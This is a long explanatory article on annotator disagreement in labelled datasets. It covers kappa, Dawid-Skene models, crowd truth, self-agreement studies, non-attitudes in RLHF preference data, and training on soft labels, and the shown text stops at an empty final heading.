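# Annotator disagreement as signal: soft labels, annotator models, jury learning and their place in RLHF

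## What is annotator disagreement, and why did some researchers stop treating it as noise?

Software that sorts text, such as a filter for toxic comments, usually learns from examples labelled by people, called annotators. Suppose five annotators read the same comment, and three mark it toxic while two mark it not toxic. This is annotator disagreement. Dataset builders usually keep only the label with the most votes, called the majority label. They record the comment as "toxic" and discard the five individual votes.

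A comment that all five annotators found toxic gets the same majority label as one that three of them found toxic, so a system trained on these labels can't distinguish a clear case from a 3–2 split. The label also omits who cast each vote. Nobody can tell from it whether the two dissenters were the only annotators who speak the comment's dialect, or whether the same two people dissent on every comment of this kind.

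For decades, most researchers saw little loss in discarding outvoted answers because they considered them mistakes. Since about 2015, a growing number have argued that many of these answers carry information about the comment being labeled or the people who read it, and that datasets should keep them.

### How votes become a gold label

Developers train a system by adjusting it until its outputs match the labels in a dataset. They test it by counting how often its outputs match the labels on examples held back from training. Both tasks are much simpler when each item has one right answer, so developers often use the majority label. People who treat that label as the truth call it the gold label or the ground truth.

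Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, describe the traditional routine. Developers design the task, write instructions, have two or more annotators label a sample independently, and measure how far they agree. If agreement is too low, they revise the task or the instructions and repeat the process. Once it is high enough, they let a single annotator label each item. Crowdsourcing, in which many strangers do small paid tasks online, later made it cheap to collect several votes on every item, which then have to be combined. Munir, Kapania and colleagues (2026), in *The Consensus Trap*, reviewed 346 papers published between 2020 and 2025 and describe majority voting as still the standard practice. Their review is qualitative and openly critical.

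### Kappa, and why low agreement looked like bad data

There is normally no answer key against which to check the annotators, so the field turned to agreement as a stand-in for quality. Raw agreement is misleading when one label is very common. If nearly every comment is harmless, two people who click "not toxic" without reading will match almost every time. Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen published in 1960, discounts the matches that luck would produce:

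κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two annotators label the same 100 comments, and each marks 20 of them toxic. They agree on 10 toxic comments and 70 harmless ones, or 80% of the total. Given how often each uses the two labels, by chance they would both choose "toxic" on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of comments and "not toxic" on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, for a total of 68%. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. If each annotator had marked half the comments toxic, chance agreement would have been 50% and the same 80% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.6, so kappa depends on the mix of labels as well as on the annotators.

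People who treat a low kappa as proof of bad data are assuming that every item has one correct label. Under that assumption, whenever two annotators give different answers, at least one is wrong, so it makes sense to tighten the instructions, retrain the annotators or throw out the troublesome items.

Passonneau and Carpenter accept the premise but still think agreement is a poor guide to quality. If two annotators are each right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question and their mistakes are independent, they will both be wrong on 4% of items, and those items count as agreement. A developer also can't tell from a low agreement score which annotator is weaker or how confident to be in the label of any particular item.

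### Dawid and Skene: one hidden truth, several fallible annotators

Statisticians already had a way to get that information. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, considered patient records, where several doctors may take the same patient's history and record different answers. They assumed that each item has one true answer, which nobody can observe, and that each observer has a personal pattern of errors. For instance, an annotator might catch most toxic comments but also flag many harmless ones.

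The true answers and the annotators' error rates are both unknown, but either could be estimated from the other. The EM algorithm (expectation-maximisation), which Dawid and Skene call "slow but sure", alternates between the two estimates. It can start from a rough guess at the answers, such as the majority labels, and estimate each annotator's error rates as if the guess were correct. It then uses those rates to recalculate how probable each answer is for each item, re-estimates the error rates, and repeats until the estimates settle.

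Passonneau and Carpenter work through a case with two categories and three annotators, in which the vote goes 2–1 and the majority loses. With "toxic" and "not toxic" as the categories, and with 20% of all comments toxic, their numbers look like this:

| Annotator | Vote on this comment | Says "toxic" when the comment is toxic | Says "toxic" when it is not |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | toxic | 75% | 40% |
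| B | toxic | 65% | 30% |
| C | not toxic | 90% | 20% |

The weight for "toxic" is its base rate times the chance that a toxic comment would draw these three votes: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975. For "not toxic", the product is 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768. Scaled to add up to one, these give probabilities of 0.11 for toxic and 0.89 for not toxic. A and B's two votes don't outweigh C's because A and B often raise false alarms, C rarely misses a toxic comment, and toxic comments are uncommon.

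The 0.89 expresses confidence about a single hidden answer, not the share of people who would find the comment harmless. Xu and Jurgens (2026) point out in *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of the methods that grew out of this work, that models of this family attribute disagreement to unreliable annotators rather than to ambiguous items. An annotator who reads a word as friendly banter where the others read an insult therefore gets a high error rate.

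That may be reasonable for some tasks. Passonneau and Carpenter applied the method to word senses, which involves deciding which dictionary meaning a word has in a given sentence. They collected votes from up to 25 crowdsourced annotators per sentence, and the model gave most sentences a label with high certainty, even for words on which trained annotators had shown low agreement. So collecting more votes and combining them better can resolve a lot of apparent disagreement. But the model's certainty depends on assuming that there is one right sense, so it isn't evidence for that assumption.

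### From noise to signal

Aroyo and Welty (2015) attacked that premise in *Truth Is a Lie*. They had annotators read sentences from medical text and say which relation, such as "treats" or "causes", each sentence expressed between two marked terms. Everyone agreed on a sentence stating that antibiotics are the first treatment for typhus. Annotators split on another sentence, which reports that antibiotics were in short supply during the Second World War and that people used DDT against the insects that carry typhus. The split was reasonable, because a reader has to infer from that sentence that antibiotics treat the disease. Annotators disagreed more when a sentence expressed the relation less clearly, so Aroyo and Welty claimed that "disagreement is not noise but signal".

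They listed seven "myths" of annotation: that each example has one true reading, that disagreement is bad, that detailed guidelines help, that one annotator per example is enough, that experts do better, that all examples are equally good, and that labels stay valid forever. Their point about guidelines perhaps challenges the older practice most. One well-known set of guidelines told annotators to treat geographic relations as static, so a sentence about Monica Lewinsky coming somewhere to escape the chaos of the capital counted as placing her in the capital. Such a rule makes annotators agree more often but makes the data worse. Their experts also tended to mark a causal relation because they knew it to be true, even where the sentence didn't state it.

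Aroyo and Welty proposed replacing the gold label with "crowd truth". They collect about 15 answers per sentence, count how often each answer was given, and score how strongly the counts favour a single answer. Their formula would give the 3–2 comment a score of 3 / √(3² + 2²), about 0.83, and a unanimous one a score of 1. Sentences with low scores then get less weight in training and testing.

Aroyo and Welty still classify annotators as low quality if they persistently disagree with the crowd and agree with no one else in it. This test catches people who click at random, but it could also catch an honest annotator whose perspective no one else in the pool shares. Aroyo and Welty also make the much broader claim that "outside mathematics, truth is entirely relative". Their experiments don't establish this, and their method requires only that some sentences are vague.

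By 2021 several groups had trained systems on annotator disagreement, but most still tested them against gold labels. On such a test, "not toxic" is equally wrong whether three of five annotators called the comment toxic or all five did. Basile, Fell and colleagues (2021) argued in *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation* that this hides how well systems perform. They traced disagreement to the annotator, the text and the occasion, since the same person may answer differently on another day or when not paying attention. They also pointed to disagreement in tasks that look objective, such as tagging words as nouns or verbs.

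Not all researchers favoured this approach. Samuel Bowman and George Dahl had just proposed finding and removing biases and artefacts in test data, and Beata Beigman Klebanov and Eyal Beigman had suggested in 2009 that researchers test only on items about which annotators agree. One advantage of testing on clear cases is that the score has a definite meaning. Basile and colleagues replied that this approach improves scores by discarding information about the task. The choice of test items depends largely on what the test is for. If a filter will have to handle contested comments every day, a test that excludes them is a poor guide to how it will behave.

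Researchers had meanwhile been describing the same thing under different names, and Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, proposed "human label variation" as a common term. It covers plausible variation in annotation, where people give their best judgment and still differ because the text is ambiguous, they are unsure, they hold different opinions, or more than one answer is correct. It excludes errors, such as slips of attention. Plank preferred "variation" because "disagreement" suggests that the competing views can't all hold. She wrote that majority labels make sense for questions on which people largely agree, such as whether a picture contains a bird, but much less often for questions such as whether a comment is toxic. She asked dataset builders to release annotator-level labels, meaning every annotator's own answer. The definition is hard to apply without some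 way to tell errors from genuine variation, a problem she conceded the field had largely neglected.

The wider position is called perspectivism. Cabitza, Campagner and Basile (2023), in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, distinguished a weak and a strong form. Weak perspectivists gather many judgments on each item but may still reduce them to one label by vote or discussion. Strong perspectivists keep all the judgments through training or testing. The simplest way is to copy each item once per vote, so that the opening comment appears five times, three times labelled toxic and twice labelled not toxic. Others train on a soft label, here 60% toxic and 40% not toxic, or predict each annotator's answer separately, as in jury learning, where the developer chooses which annotators' predicted answers determine the result.

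The difference between the two forms matters because under the weak form, our comment can still end up in the dataset labeled simply "toxic", as it was at the start.

Cabitza and colleagues also asked how well a majority label represents the people who produced it. In one study of emotion recognition, annotators matched the majority less than half the time on average. In another study, 13 radiologists diagnosed 427 images, and none matched the majority on more than 89% of them. A set of majority labels can therefore be one that hardly any annotator fully agrees with. The majority may still have been right about the images, and in medicine, unlike with insults, a later test could often settle the diagnosis.

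### Where the same votes reappear

The question arose again on a larger scale with chat models, which developers train using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A language model writes two responses to the same request, and an annotator picks the better one. Developers use many such comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to score responses, with preferred ones scoring higher, usually using the Bradley-Terry formula. They then train the language model to write responses that score well. If three of five annotators prefer the first response, the developer faces the same choice as with the toxic comment. According to Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *Position*, the major public datasets of this kind either have a single annotator for each comparison or merge several answers into one.

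## How much disagreement is real difference, and how much is error?

A 3–2 vote on a comment can have several causes. The text may be ambiguous, like the sentence about DDT and typhus that split Aroyo and Welty's annotators. The task may be unclear. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out that when annotators have to pick the more "helpful" response, one may take the word to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Annotators who understand both the text and the task may still differ. Xu and Jurgens cite research in which members of a community labelled gang-related language differently from academic annotators. Some votes are mistakes, as when an annotator gave 91 points to a chatbot reply that only repeated the user's words.

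A developer would want to record ambiguity, rewrite unclear tasks, keep differences of view along with who holds them, and remove mistakes. But all four can produce the same 3–2 vote, so the developer needs evidence beyond the vote to tell them apart.

### Asking many more people

If disagreement were only random error, extra votes would cluster around one answer. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested this in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (2019) using natural language inference, a task in which annotators read one sentence and judge whether a second is true. For example, almost anyone who reads "Three dogs on a sidewalk" would infer that there is more than one dog.

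For "Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences", Pavlick and Kwiatkowski took 100 sentence pairs from each of five existing datasets and showed each pair to 50 annotators, who moved a slider between "definitely not true" and "definitely true". They removed annotators whose ratings correlated poorly with everyone else's or who had given too few usable ratings. This left 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

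Noise around a single answer should produce a single bell curve, which might be wide if the pair is hard. For each pair, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski used some of the ratings to fit a single bell curve and a mixture that could include several, then checked which better predicted ten held-out ratings. In 20% of pairs, the mixture had a second cluster with more than a fifth of the weight. Extra clusters generally helped predict the held-out ratings, so they weren't flukes of the sample. Annotators split, for example, over whether "swatting" something has to be forceful and whether a thing must be true because someone confesses it.

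For most pairs, however, a single cluster, meaning one answer with some scatter around it, described the ratings about as well as anything more complicated. People often cite this study as evidence that disagreement is inherent in language, and it is good evidence of that for the remaining pairs, which are a substantial minority.

Missing context doesn't seem to explain the splits. Annotators might fill in the gaps differently, but their ratings varied more when they had more context. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski built a second set of items and showed annotators either two words, two sentences, or a full paragraph followed by a sentence. The variance of the ratings rose from 0.34 for words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. For example, annotators broadly agreed that boating may or may not involve picnicking, but divided after reading a paragraph about boating on a particular canal.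 Some of the extra variance could come from fatigue, since longer texts are more tiring. But fatigue should scatter ratings, not sort them into clusters, and the evidence for separate clusters also grew between words and sentences, though not between sentences and paragraphs.

*What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?* (Nie et al., 2020) took the same approach with ChaosNLI, a dataset in which many more annotators than usual labeled each item.

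A large crowd can show that a split will recur, but not that both sides are reasonable. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) gives an example using sentences such as "she began the book", where the reader has to supply the missing activity. Annotators disagreed about what followed from these sentences even though only one label was typically correct, because some of them had trouble imagining a scenario other than the first one that came to mind. Fifty annotators would presumably split in much the same way.

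### Do the splits follow the people?

Xu and Jurgens, citing Maarten Sap and colleagues (2022) among others, report that annotators' political and racial attitudes correlate with their toxicity ratings, including their ratings of African American English. Random slips shouldn't depend on an annotator's politics, so this suggests that some of the disagreement isn't random error. Another study they cite found that moral values influence judgments of offensiveness more than geography or cultural background does.

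To examine such patterns, researchers need datasets with enough annotators from different groups. Lora Aroyo and colleagues (2023) built DICES for this purpose. According to Xu and colleagues, Aroyo's team deliberately recruited a wide range of people to give opinions on AI safety, so that others could compare ratings across demographic categories.

Xu and Jurgens note that demographic attributes don't consistently explain differences between annotators in tasks with less social content, such as judging word similarity or natural language inference. Even where groups differ on average, a group's average may poorly predict any one member's labels.

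A correlation with attitudes also doesn't settle whether a disagreement is a real difference or an error. Annotators who don't speak a dialect might read a friendly phrase in it as an insult. Their votes would be systematic, so a larger sample of similar people would repeat them. Whether those votes reflect a perspective on the comment or a failure to understand it depends on what the developer asked the annotators to judge.

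### Asking the same person twice

Suppose 60% of the votes on a comment are "toxic". Two different large pools of annotators could have produced this result. In one, 60% of people always call the comment toxic and 40% never do. In the other, everyone is torn and says "toxic" 60% of the time. Two annotators picked at random agree 52% of the time in either pool (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). More votes won't distinguish the pools either, because both will keep giving 60%.

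A second round with the same people will. In the pool with two camps, everyone repeats their earlier answer. In the pool of torn annotators, people agree with themselves only 52% of the time, which is no more often than they agree with a stranger. For any yes-or-no question, if p is an annotator's own chance of saying "toxic", the averages obey a simple rule:

self-agreement − agreement between annotators = 2 × variance of p across annotators

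The rule assumes that people answer the second time without recalling their first answer. If everyone has the same p, the gap is zero, however much they disagree.

Few studies measure how often annotators agree with themselves, which would help separate real difference from error. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found 56 that measured self-agreement. They then ran an experiment with 50 items from each of four tasks. Thirty annotators began, and 16 completed all four tasks twice, two weeks apart.

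| Task | Two annotators agree | One annotator agrees with their earlier answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is the text offensive? | 68.3% | 74.4% |
| Is the sentiment positive, negative or objective? | 63.6% | 69.2% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 58.6% | 72.6% |
| Does this expression refer to something? | 76.2% | 80.5% |
| Overall | 66.7% | 74.2% |

Annotators contradicted each other on about 33% of items and themselves on about 26%. So one person's inconsistency is large enough to account for much of the apparent difference between people on these items. A few careless annotators don't explain this inconsistency, since even the most consistent of the 16 matched their earlier answers only 81.5% of the time, and the least consistent 67.5%. The gap between the two rates is, a little surprisingly, widest for inference and much narrower for offensiveness, which people usually consider more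 subjective.

The experiment was small, and Abercrombie and colleagues chose items on which earlier annotators had disagreed, so agreement may well be higher in a typical dataset. They also hoped to use self-agreement and agreement between annotators to sort items by the cause of disagreement. High self-agreement with low agreement between annotators would indicate subjectivity, and low values of both would indicate ambiguity, difficulty or poor work. Two researchers tested this by labelling items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. Their labels had no significant relation to the agreement scores, and they had trouble agreeing with each other, with kappas between 0.02 and 0.47. Repeating items can therefore separate stable answers from unstable ones, but nobody has shown that it can separate ambiguity from subjectivity.

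An unstable answer isn't necessarily a mistake, either. An annotator who sees two good readings of a text may reasonably favour a different one two weeks later. Expertise doesn't seem to prevent this. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) had one expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and label each segment's function, three times per myth, with gaps of five weeks to ten months. The segment boundaries were fairly stable, with kappas from 0.47 to 0.73, but the kappas for the labels were only 0.17 to 0.29. The expert had devised the labelling scheme, so unfamiliarity with it doesn't explain the inconsistency. But this was one person doing an unusually interpretive task, and other experts may be more consistent.

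### Answers with no preference behind them

Ghafouri and colleagues apply this worry to RLHF, drawing on decades of survey research, beginning with a 1964 study by Philip Converse. Converse found that on several political issues, the same people gave close to random answers when asked again later. Many apparently had no opinion but answered anyway. Ghafouri and colleagues call such a response a non-attitude and distinguish it from three other types. Their examples come from PRISM, a dataset in which people score chatbot replies, and in each example the same annotator scores the same reply more than once.

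| Response type | What lies behind the answer | Example | What they would do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference; the person answers because the task requires it | A routine reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A judgment made on the spot from whatever seems important at that moment | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret the answer cautiously |
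| Measurement artefact | Confusion, inattention or a fault in the task | A reply that only repeated the user's message scored 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen the annotators |
| Genuine preference | A real view, though perhaps an unsettled one | A reply agreeing with a political statement scored 63 and 85 | Train on it and preserve differences between people |

Several tests have been proposed to separate real preferences from error. A developer can repeat an item in a later session, since people with no preference should struggle to reproduce their answer. Rewording a question without changing its meaning should expose preferences that annotators construct from surface details, and reversing the order of two responses should catch people who answer hastily. A developer can also check whether someone takes a coherent position across several items that involve the same value. None of these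 tests would catch an annotator who always reads "helpful" as "informative", because that person's answers are consistent. Detecting this requires interviews or a statistical comparison of how different groups respond to the same items.

In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which an annotator's scores for identical content differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. The sample contains only inconsistent answers, so we can't use these counts to estimate how common non-attitudes are. Because all 44 cases had failed the same repeat test, the researchers sorted them by judging, among other things, whether anyone could plausibly hold a stable preference about the content. That seems right for "Hello", but it is a judgment about the item, and another researcher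 might classify some cases differently.

The rewording test used PluriHarms, in which annotators rate how harmful a request to a chatbot is from 0 to 100. The dataset had three pairs of requests that the researchers considered equivalent. In 16.7% of the comparisons, an annotator's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to the other version. The rate was only 5% for a pair of harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, so wording seems to matter more for technical or alarming requests. It is hard to conclude much more from three pairs.

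Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms reverses the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and shifts mean ratings by 13.2 points. They use a different meaning of "inconsistent" here. They compared the variance of each annotator's ratings of different prompts on one theme, such as self-harm, with that of a random selection of the same person's ratings. Annotators whose ratings varied a lot within themes counted as inconsistent.

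Consistency of ratings within a subject is a doubtful measure of whether someone has real preferences. Prompts on self-harm range from questions about how to avoid risks to requests for dangerous instructions. An annotator who distinguishes between them will have more varied ratings than one who marks everything on the subject as harmful. This could partly explain why the annotators counted as more consistent were also stricter. The 13.2-point difference is between the mean ratings of the more and less consistent halves, so dropping the less consistent half would move the overall mean by only about half as much.

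The 18.6% is also hard to interpret. Ghafouri and colleagues simulated small panels by repeatedly drawing five annotators. Drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts compared with panels from the full pool, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. They don't explain how the percentage follows from these counts, and they don't compare the result with dropping a random half of the annotators, which would presumably change some close verdicts too. They also leave open whether filtering improves a reward model. If the measure partly picks out people with a more permissive view of harm, filtering would remove the kind of difference perspectivists want to keep.

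The repeated greetings and reworded requests better support the paper's main argument that an annotator's click doesn't always reflect a preference. It is unclear how far this undermines preference data in general. Xu and colleagues cite an analysis of two preference datasets that attributed fewer than a quarter of disagreements to pure annotation error, but an annotator might not repeat an answer even if it contains no such error.

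### Is there a rule to get wrong?

Paul Röttger and colleagues (2022) proposed that dataset builders decide what disagreement will mean before collecting any labels. In a prescriptive task, the builder writes one rule and wants every annotator to apply it. The instructions might define a comment as toxic if it contains any word on a list of slurs. If two annotators then give different answers, at least one has misapplied the rule, so their disagreement is error. In a descriptive task, the builder wants to know what the annotators believe and might ask whether they personally find the comment toxic, so their disagreement is part of the data.

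Researchers on natural language inference argued over much the same choice in the 2000s. According to Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, Annie Zaenen and colleagues wanted a more precise definition of which inferences count, while Christopher Manning wanted tasks that feel natural to untrained annotators. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski sided with Manning and kept their instructions light. If they had told annotators to treat swatting as forceful, one of the two clusters for that pair would have been errors, even if everyone still understood the word the same way as before. So the share of disagreement that is error depends on the task.

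Annotators still make mistakes in descriptive tasks, such as accidental clicks. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel et al., 2024) addresses the problem of separating these errors from human label variation. Drawing on this work, Xu and colleagues count a label as an error when the annotator gave it for an invalid reason, such as misunderstanding the instructions. By this definition, the number of annotators who chose a label doesn't determine whether it is valid, so developers also have to find out why they chose it.

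In prescriptive tasks, annotators may break a rule because they were careless or because the rule was vague. If it was vague, their disagreement is a reason to rewrite it. A clear rule can still be a bad one, and Aroyo and Welty found that some guidelines raised agreement but made the labels worse. Many real tasks fall between the two types. A developer who supplies two pages of guidelines on toxicity and then asks annotators to use their own judgment will find it hard to interpret a dissenting vote.

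### What to measure before calling it signal

Once a developer has chosen a descriptive task, the most useful addition is probably a set of repeated items. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person for a usable estimate. They calculate that a 5% repeat rate would add $250 to a $5,000 budget.

Abercrombie and colleagues found two earlier studies that compared different intervals between repeats, and in both, annotators became less consistent as the interval grew. Repeats on the same afternoon may therefore partly measure memory and make opinions look firmer than they are. Ghafouri and colleagues prefer separate sessions but would accept repeats within one session if at least 20 other items come in between. The two-week gap is harder to organise, and some annotators drop out, as may have happened in Abercrombie and colleagues'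 own experiment.

The developer also needs several annotators per item and an identifier for each annotator, so that it can compare self-agreement with agreement between people. A smaller sample of reworded items and written reasons would help show whether annotators are responding to the content and understood the question as intended. If annotators answer consistently under these checks, and the same split appears in a fresh sample of annotators, there is a good case for treating it as a difference of view. Otherwise, a 60–40 split may still accurately predict how the next hundred people would vote, which is enough for some uses, but it isn't evidence that 40% of them hold a dissenting opinion.

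## How can a model be trained on the spread of labels?

To keep the split in a 3–2 vote, a developer can train a model on the soft label, 60% toxic and 40% not toxic, instead of the majority label. A preference pair works the same way, with 60% as the share of annotators who prefer the first response. The training target and the penalty for each prediction change, but the model's architecture can stay the same.

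### The penalty for a 3–2 vote

A classifier gives each answer a probability. Let p be the probability it gives to "toxic". Developers usually train classifiers to minimise cross-entropy, a penalty (or loss) that grows as the model gives less probability to the labelled answer. With the majority label "toxic", the loss is

majority-label loss = −ln p

With a soft label, each answer contributes in proportion to its share of the votes:

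soft loss = −0.6 ln p − 0.4 ln(1 − p)

Both are in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms.

| Model's probability for "toxic" | Majority-label loss | Soft loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.60 | 0.511 | 0.673 |
| 0.80 | 0.223 | 0.778 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 1.848 |

The soft loss is lowest at p = 0.6, where it is 0.673. It can't reach zero, because even a perfect model can't predict with certainty how the next annotator will vote. The majority-label loss is 0.511 at the same point and keeps falling as p approaches 1, so training on it pushes the model's prediction toward certainty about a comment that two of five people judged differently.

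The model computes p from a raw score called a logit, and training moves the logit in the opposite direction to the slope of the loss. That slope is p − 0.6 for the soft loss and p − 1 for the majority-label loss. At p = 0.8, the slopes are 0.2 and −0.2, so training on the same five votes lowers the logit with the soft loss and raises it with the majority-label loss.

Copying the comment once per vote, as some strong perspectivists do, gives the same result. Each "toxic" copy adds −ln p to the loss and each other copy adds −ln(1 − p), for a total of five times the soft loss. If every comment has five votes, the loss for the whole dataset is also five times as large, so the same model minimises both.

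The two methods differ when some items have more votes than others. Training on every annotation separately counts an item with 50 votes ten times as much as one with five, while soft labels give each item the same total weight. *Learning from Disagreement* (Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues, 2021) describes a dataset of about 14,000 words from Twitter posts, which annotators tagged as nouns, verbs and so on. Most words have five labels, but 946 of them, which were probably part of a tutorial, have far more, and the average across all words is 16.4. This implies that those 946 words, under 7% of the dataset, have roughly 70% of the labels, so a model trained on every annotation separately would learn mostly from them.

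### Blurry photographs

Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, tested soft labels on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs in ten categories such as cat, deer and truck. They paid 2,571 people to label 200 images each and dropped 14 who failed attention checks, which left about 51 labels per image. They called the new dataset CIFAR-10H.

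They then trained eight kinds of image-recognition network on 9,000 of these images at a time, once with the standard single labels and once with soft labels. On the 50,000 other images in CIFAR-10, soft labels raised average accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5%. On a set of deliberately atypical examples, in which an ibex counts as a deer and a zebra as a horse, accuracy rose from 49.4% to 51.4%. Cross-entropy improved much more, from 0.7 to 0.5 on the first set and from 2.9 to 1.8 on the second. Accuracy depends only on a network's top answer, whereas cross-entropy also penalises confidence in wrong answers. The networks trained on soft labels were far less confident when they were wrong and only slightly less confident when they were right.

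Perhaps any softening of the labels would have done this. To check, Peterson and colleagues first trained the networks on the 50,000 images with single labels, then trained them further on CIFAR-10H with several kinds of target. These are the losses for VGG, one of the eight networks:

| Target in the second stage | Loss against human votes | Loss against standard labels | Loss on newer images |
|---|---|---|---|
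| Standard single label | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| Artificial blends of two images and their labels | 0.47 | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| Average votes for the whole category | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| The image's own soft label | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.49 |
| One vote, drawn afresh on each pass | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.49 |

Training on each image's own soft label gave the best match to human votes, or very nearly. On the held-out images with standard labels, it did no better than training on the single label. It helped on newer images, but category averages, which give every cat the same soft label, produced most of the same gain. For another network, PyramidNet, the category averages did slightly better on these images (0.32 against 0.35). Much of the benefit on newer images may have come from learning that people mistake cats for dogs more often than for trucks, which a developer could find out with far fewer than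 51 votes per image.

The disagreement in CIFAR-10H is also unusual because, as Uma and colleagues point out, even a tiny or distorted picture shows a real object, which can't be both a cat and a deer. Individual annotators matched the standard label 95% of the time, and the majority did 99% of the time. A 60/40 soft label in this dataset mostly measures how hard the picture is to make out. The experiment is good evidence that this information helps a network, but it doesn't test what happens when people see an item clearly and still disagree about it.

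### Soft labels alongside gold labels

A developer can train a model on gold labels and soft labels together. Fornaciari, Plank and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Black & White*, built networks with two outputs, one trained to predict the gold label and the other the soft label. They added the two losses, so both outputs shaped the shared layers, and tested only the gold-label output. They included the soft label to discourage overfitting, where a network fits its training labels so closely that it does worse on new examples.

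They tried this on part-of-speech tagging, using the Twitter words, and on stemming, where annotators judged whether a stem such as "walk" belongs to a given word. They averaged ten runs of each setup. Tagging accuracy rose from 85.7% to between 86.6% and 86.8%, depending on the loss used for the second output. Stemming accuracy rose from 73.6% to between 75.3% and 77.1%.

The gold labels didn't always match the majority vote, so the second output might have helped just by supplying extra information. Fornaciari and colleagues repeated the experiment, training on majority labels instead of gold labels so that both outputs learned from the same votes. Accuracy against the gold labels still rose, by just under a point in the main tagging test and by as much as six points in stemming.

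These gains are less certain than they look. In stemming, F1, a measure that balances missed positives against false alarms, fell with two of the three losses in the first experiment and with all three in the second. Accuracy can rise while F1 falls if a model gives the more common answer more often, but the paper doesn't report whether that happened. On a separate tagging test set, cross-entropy raised accuracy by 0.43 points and Kullback-Leibler divergence, another measure of the difference between two distributions, raised it by 0.09. These two losses differ only by an amount that the model can't affect, so training with either should give almost the same result. The gap of a third of a point between them suggests that much of the 0.43 is due to chance.

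Label smoothing also discourages overconfidence but needs only the gold label. It takes a little probability from that label and spreads it over the other answers. Fornaciari and colleagues argue that soft labels are better targeted. Label smoothing would soften the label on a unanimous comment as much as the label on a comment that split annotators 3–2, while a soft label leaves the unanimous comment at 100%.

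Uma and colleagues compared the main training methods on six datasets and found that no method was best on all of them. Training on soft labels alone beat training on either majority or gold labels when a large dataset had many labels per item from accurate annotators. Otherwise, combining gold and soft labels generally gave the highest accuracy. The ranking also depended on whether they tested models against gold labels or against the spread of annotators' labels.

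CIFAR-10H is the clearest case of a dataset with many good labels. LabelMe, a collection of photographs of places, is close to the opposite. It has about 2.5 labels per image, and its annotators matched the gold label 69% of the time. Some of its categories overlap, such as "street", "tall building" and "inside city". With so few votes, a soft label can easily omit the gold answer. For one picture of a street, all the annotators chose "inside city". It makes sense that a gold label would help on LabelMe, at least if the aim is to reproduce gold labels.

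An earlier comparison by Jamison and Gurevych (2015) found no advantage for soft labels over majority or gold labels, but it measured only accuracy-type scores and used older classifiers. Uma and colleagues deliberately left out subjective tasks, and Xu and Jurgens object that this omits the differences between annotators that most interest perspectivists.

### Hate speech or merely offensive?

Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) tested soft labels on a subjective task in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*. They used HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 posts in which three annotators labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. They trained BERT, an older and fairly small language model, once on majority labels and once on soft labels.

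Both versions scored 69.1% on the test posts, getting about 80% right when the annotators had agreed and 58% when they hadn't. Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that soft labels don't solve the problem and that developers need to change how they collect annotations.

But they measured accuracy against the majority label, which left soft labels little room to help. If two of three annotators called a post hateful, a model that has learned the soft label perfectly gives "hate speech" a probability of 67%, and a model that has learned the majority label gives it 100%. Both models classify the post as hate speech. Soft labels should mainly change the model's confidence.

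Training on soft labels lowered confidence somewhat. Of the 950 test posts on which annotators disagreed, 405 were split between "hate speech" and "offensive". When the majority-label model got one of these wrong, it gave its answer an average probability of 0.71, compared with 0.65 for the soft-label model. A confidence of 0.65 is about right for the majority label in a 2–1 vote, but here the model gave it to the wrong label. The paper bases its headline claim of overconfidence on a larger gap, between 0.71 and 0.495. The lower figure comes from a third model, which makes a separate prediction for each of 106 annotators and averages them. Averaging predictions that differ tends to lower confidence anyway, and this model was also less accurate on the disputed posts, at 54.5%.

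Muhumuza and colleagues think most of these splits arise because annotators draw the line between offence and hatred in different places. HateXplain's annotators also highlighted the words that justified their labels. In 73% of the pairs who chose different labels, the two annotators shared at least 30% of their highlighted words. Most of these pairs were therefore probably reacting to the same part of the post, although one annotator could still have misunderstood it. The paper concedes that with three annotators, a 2–1 split may come from one person's misreading.

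### More items, or more labels per item?

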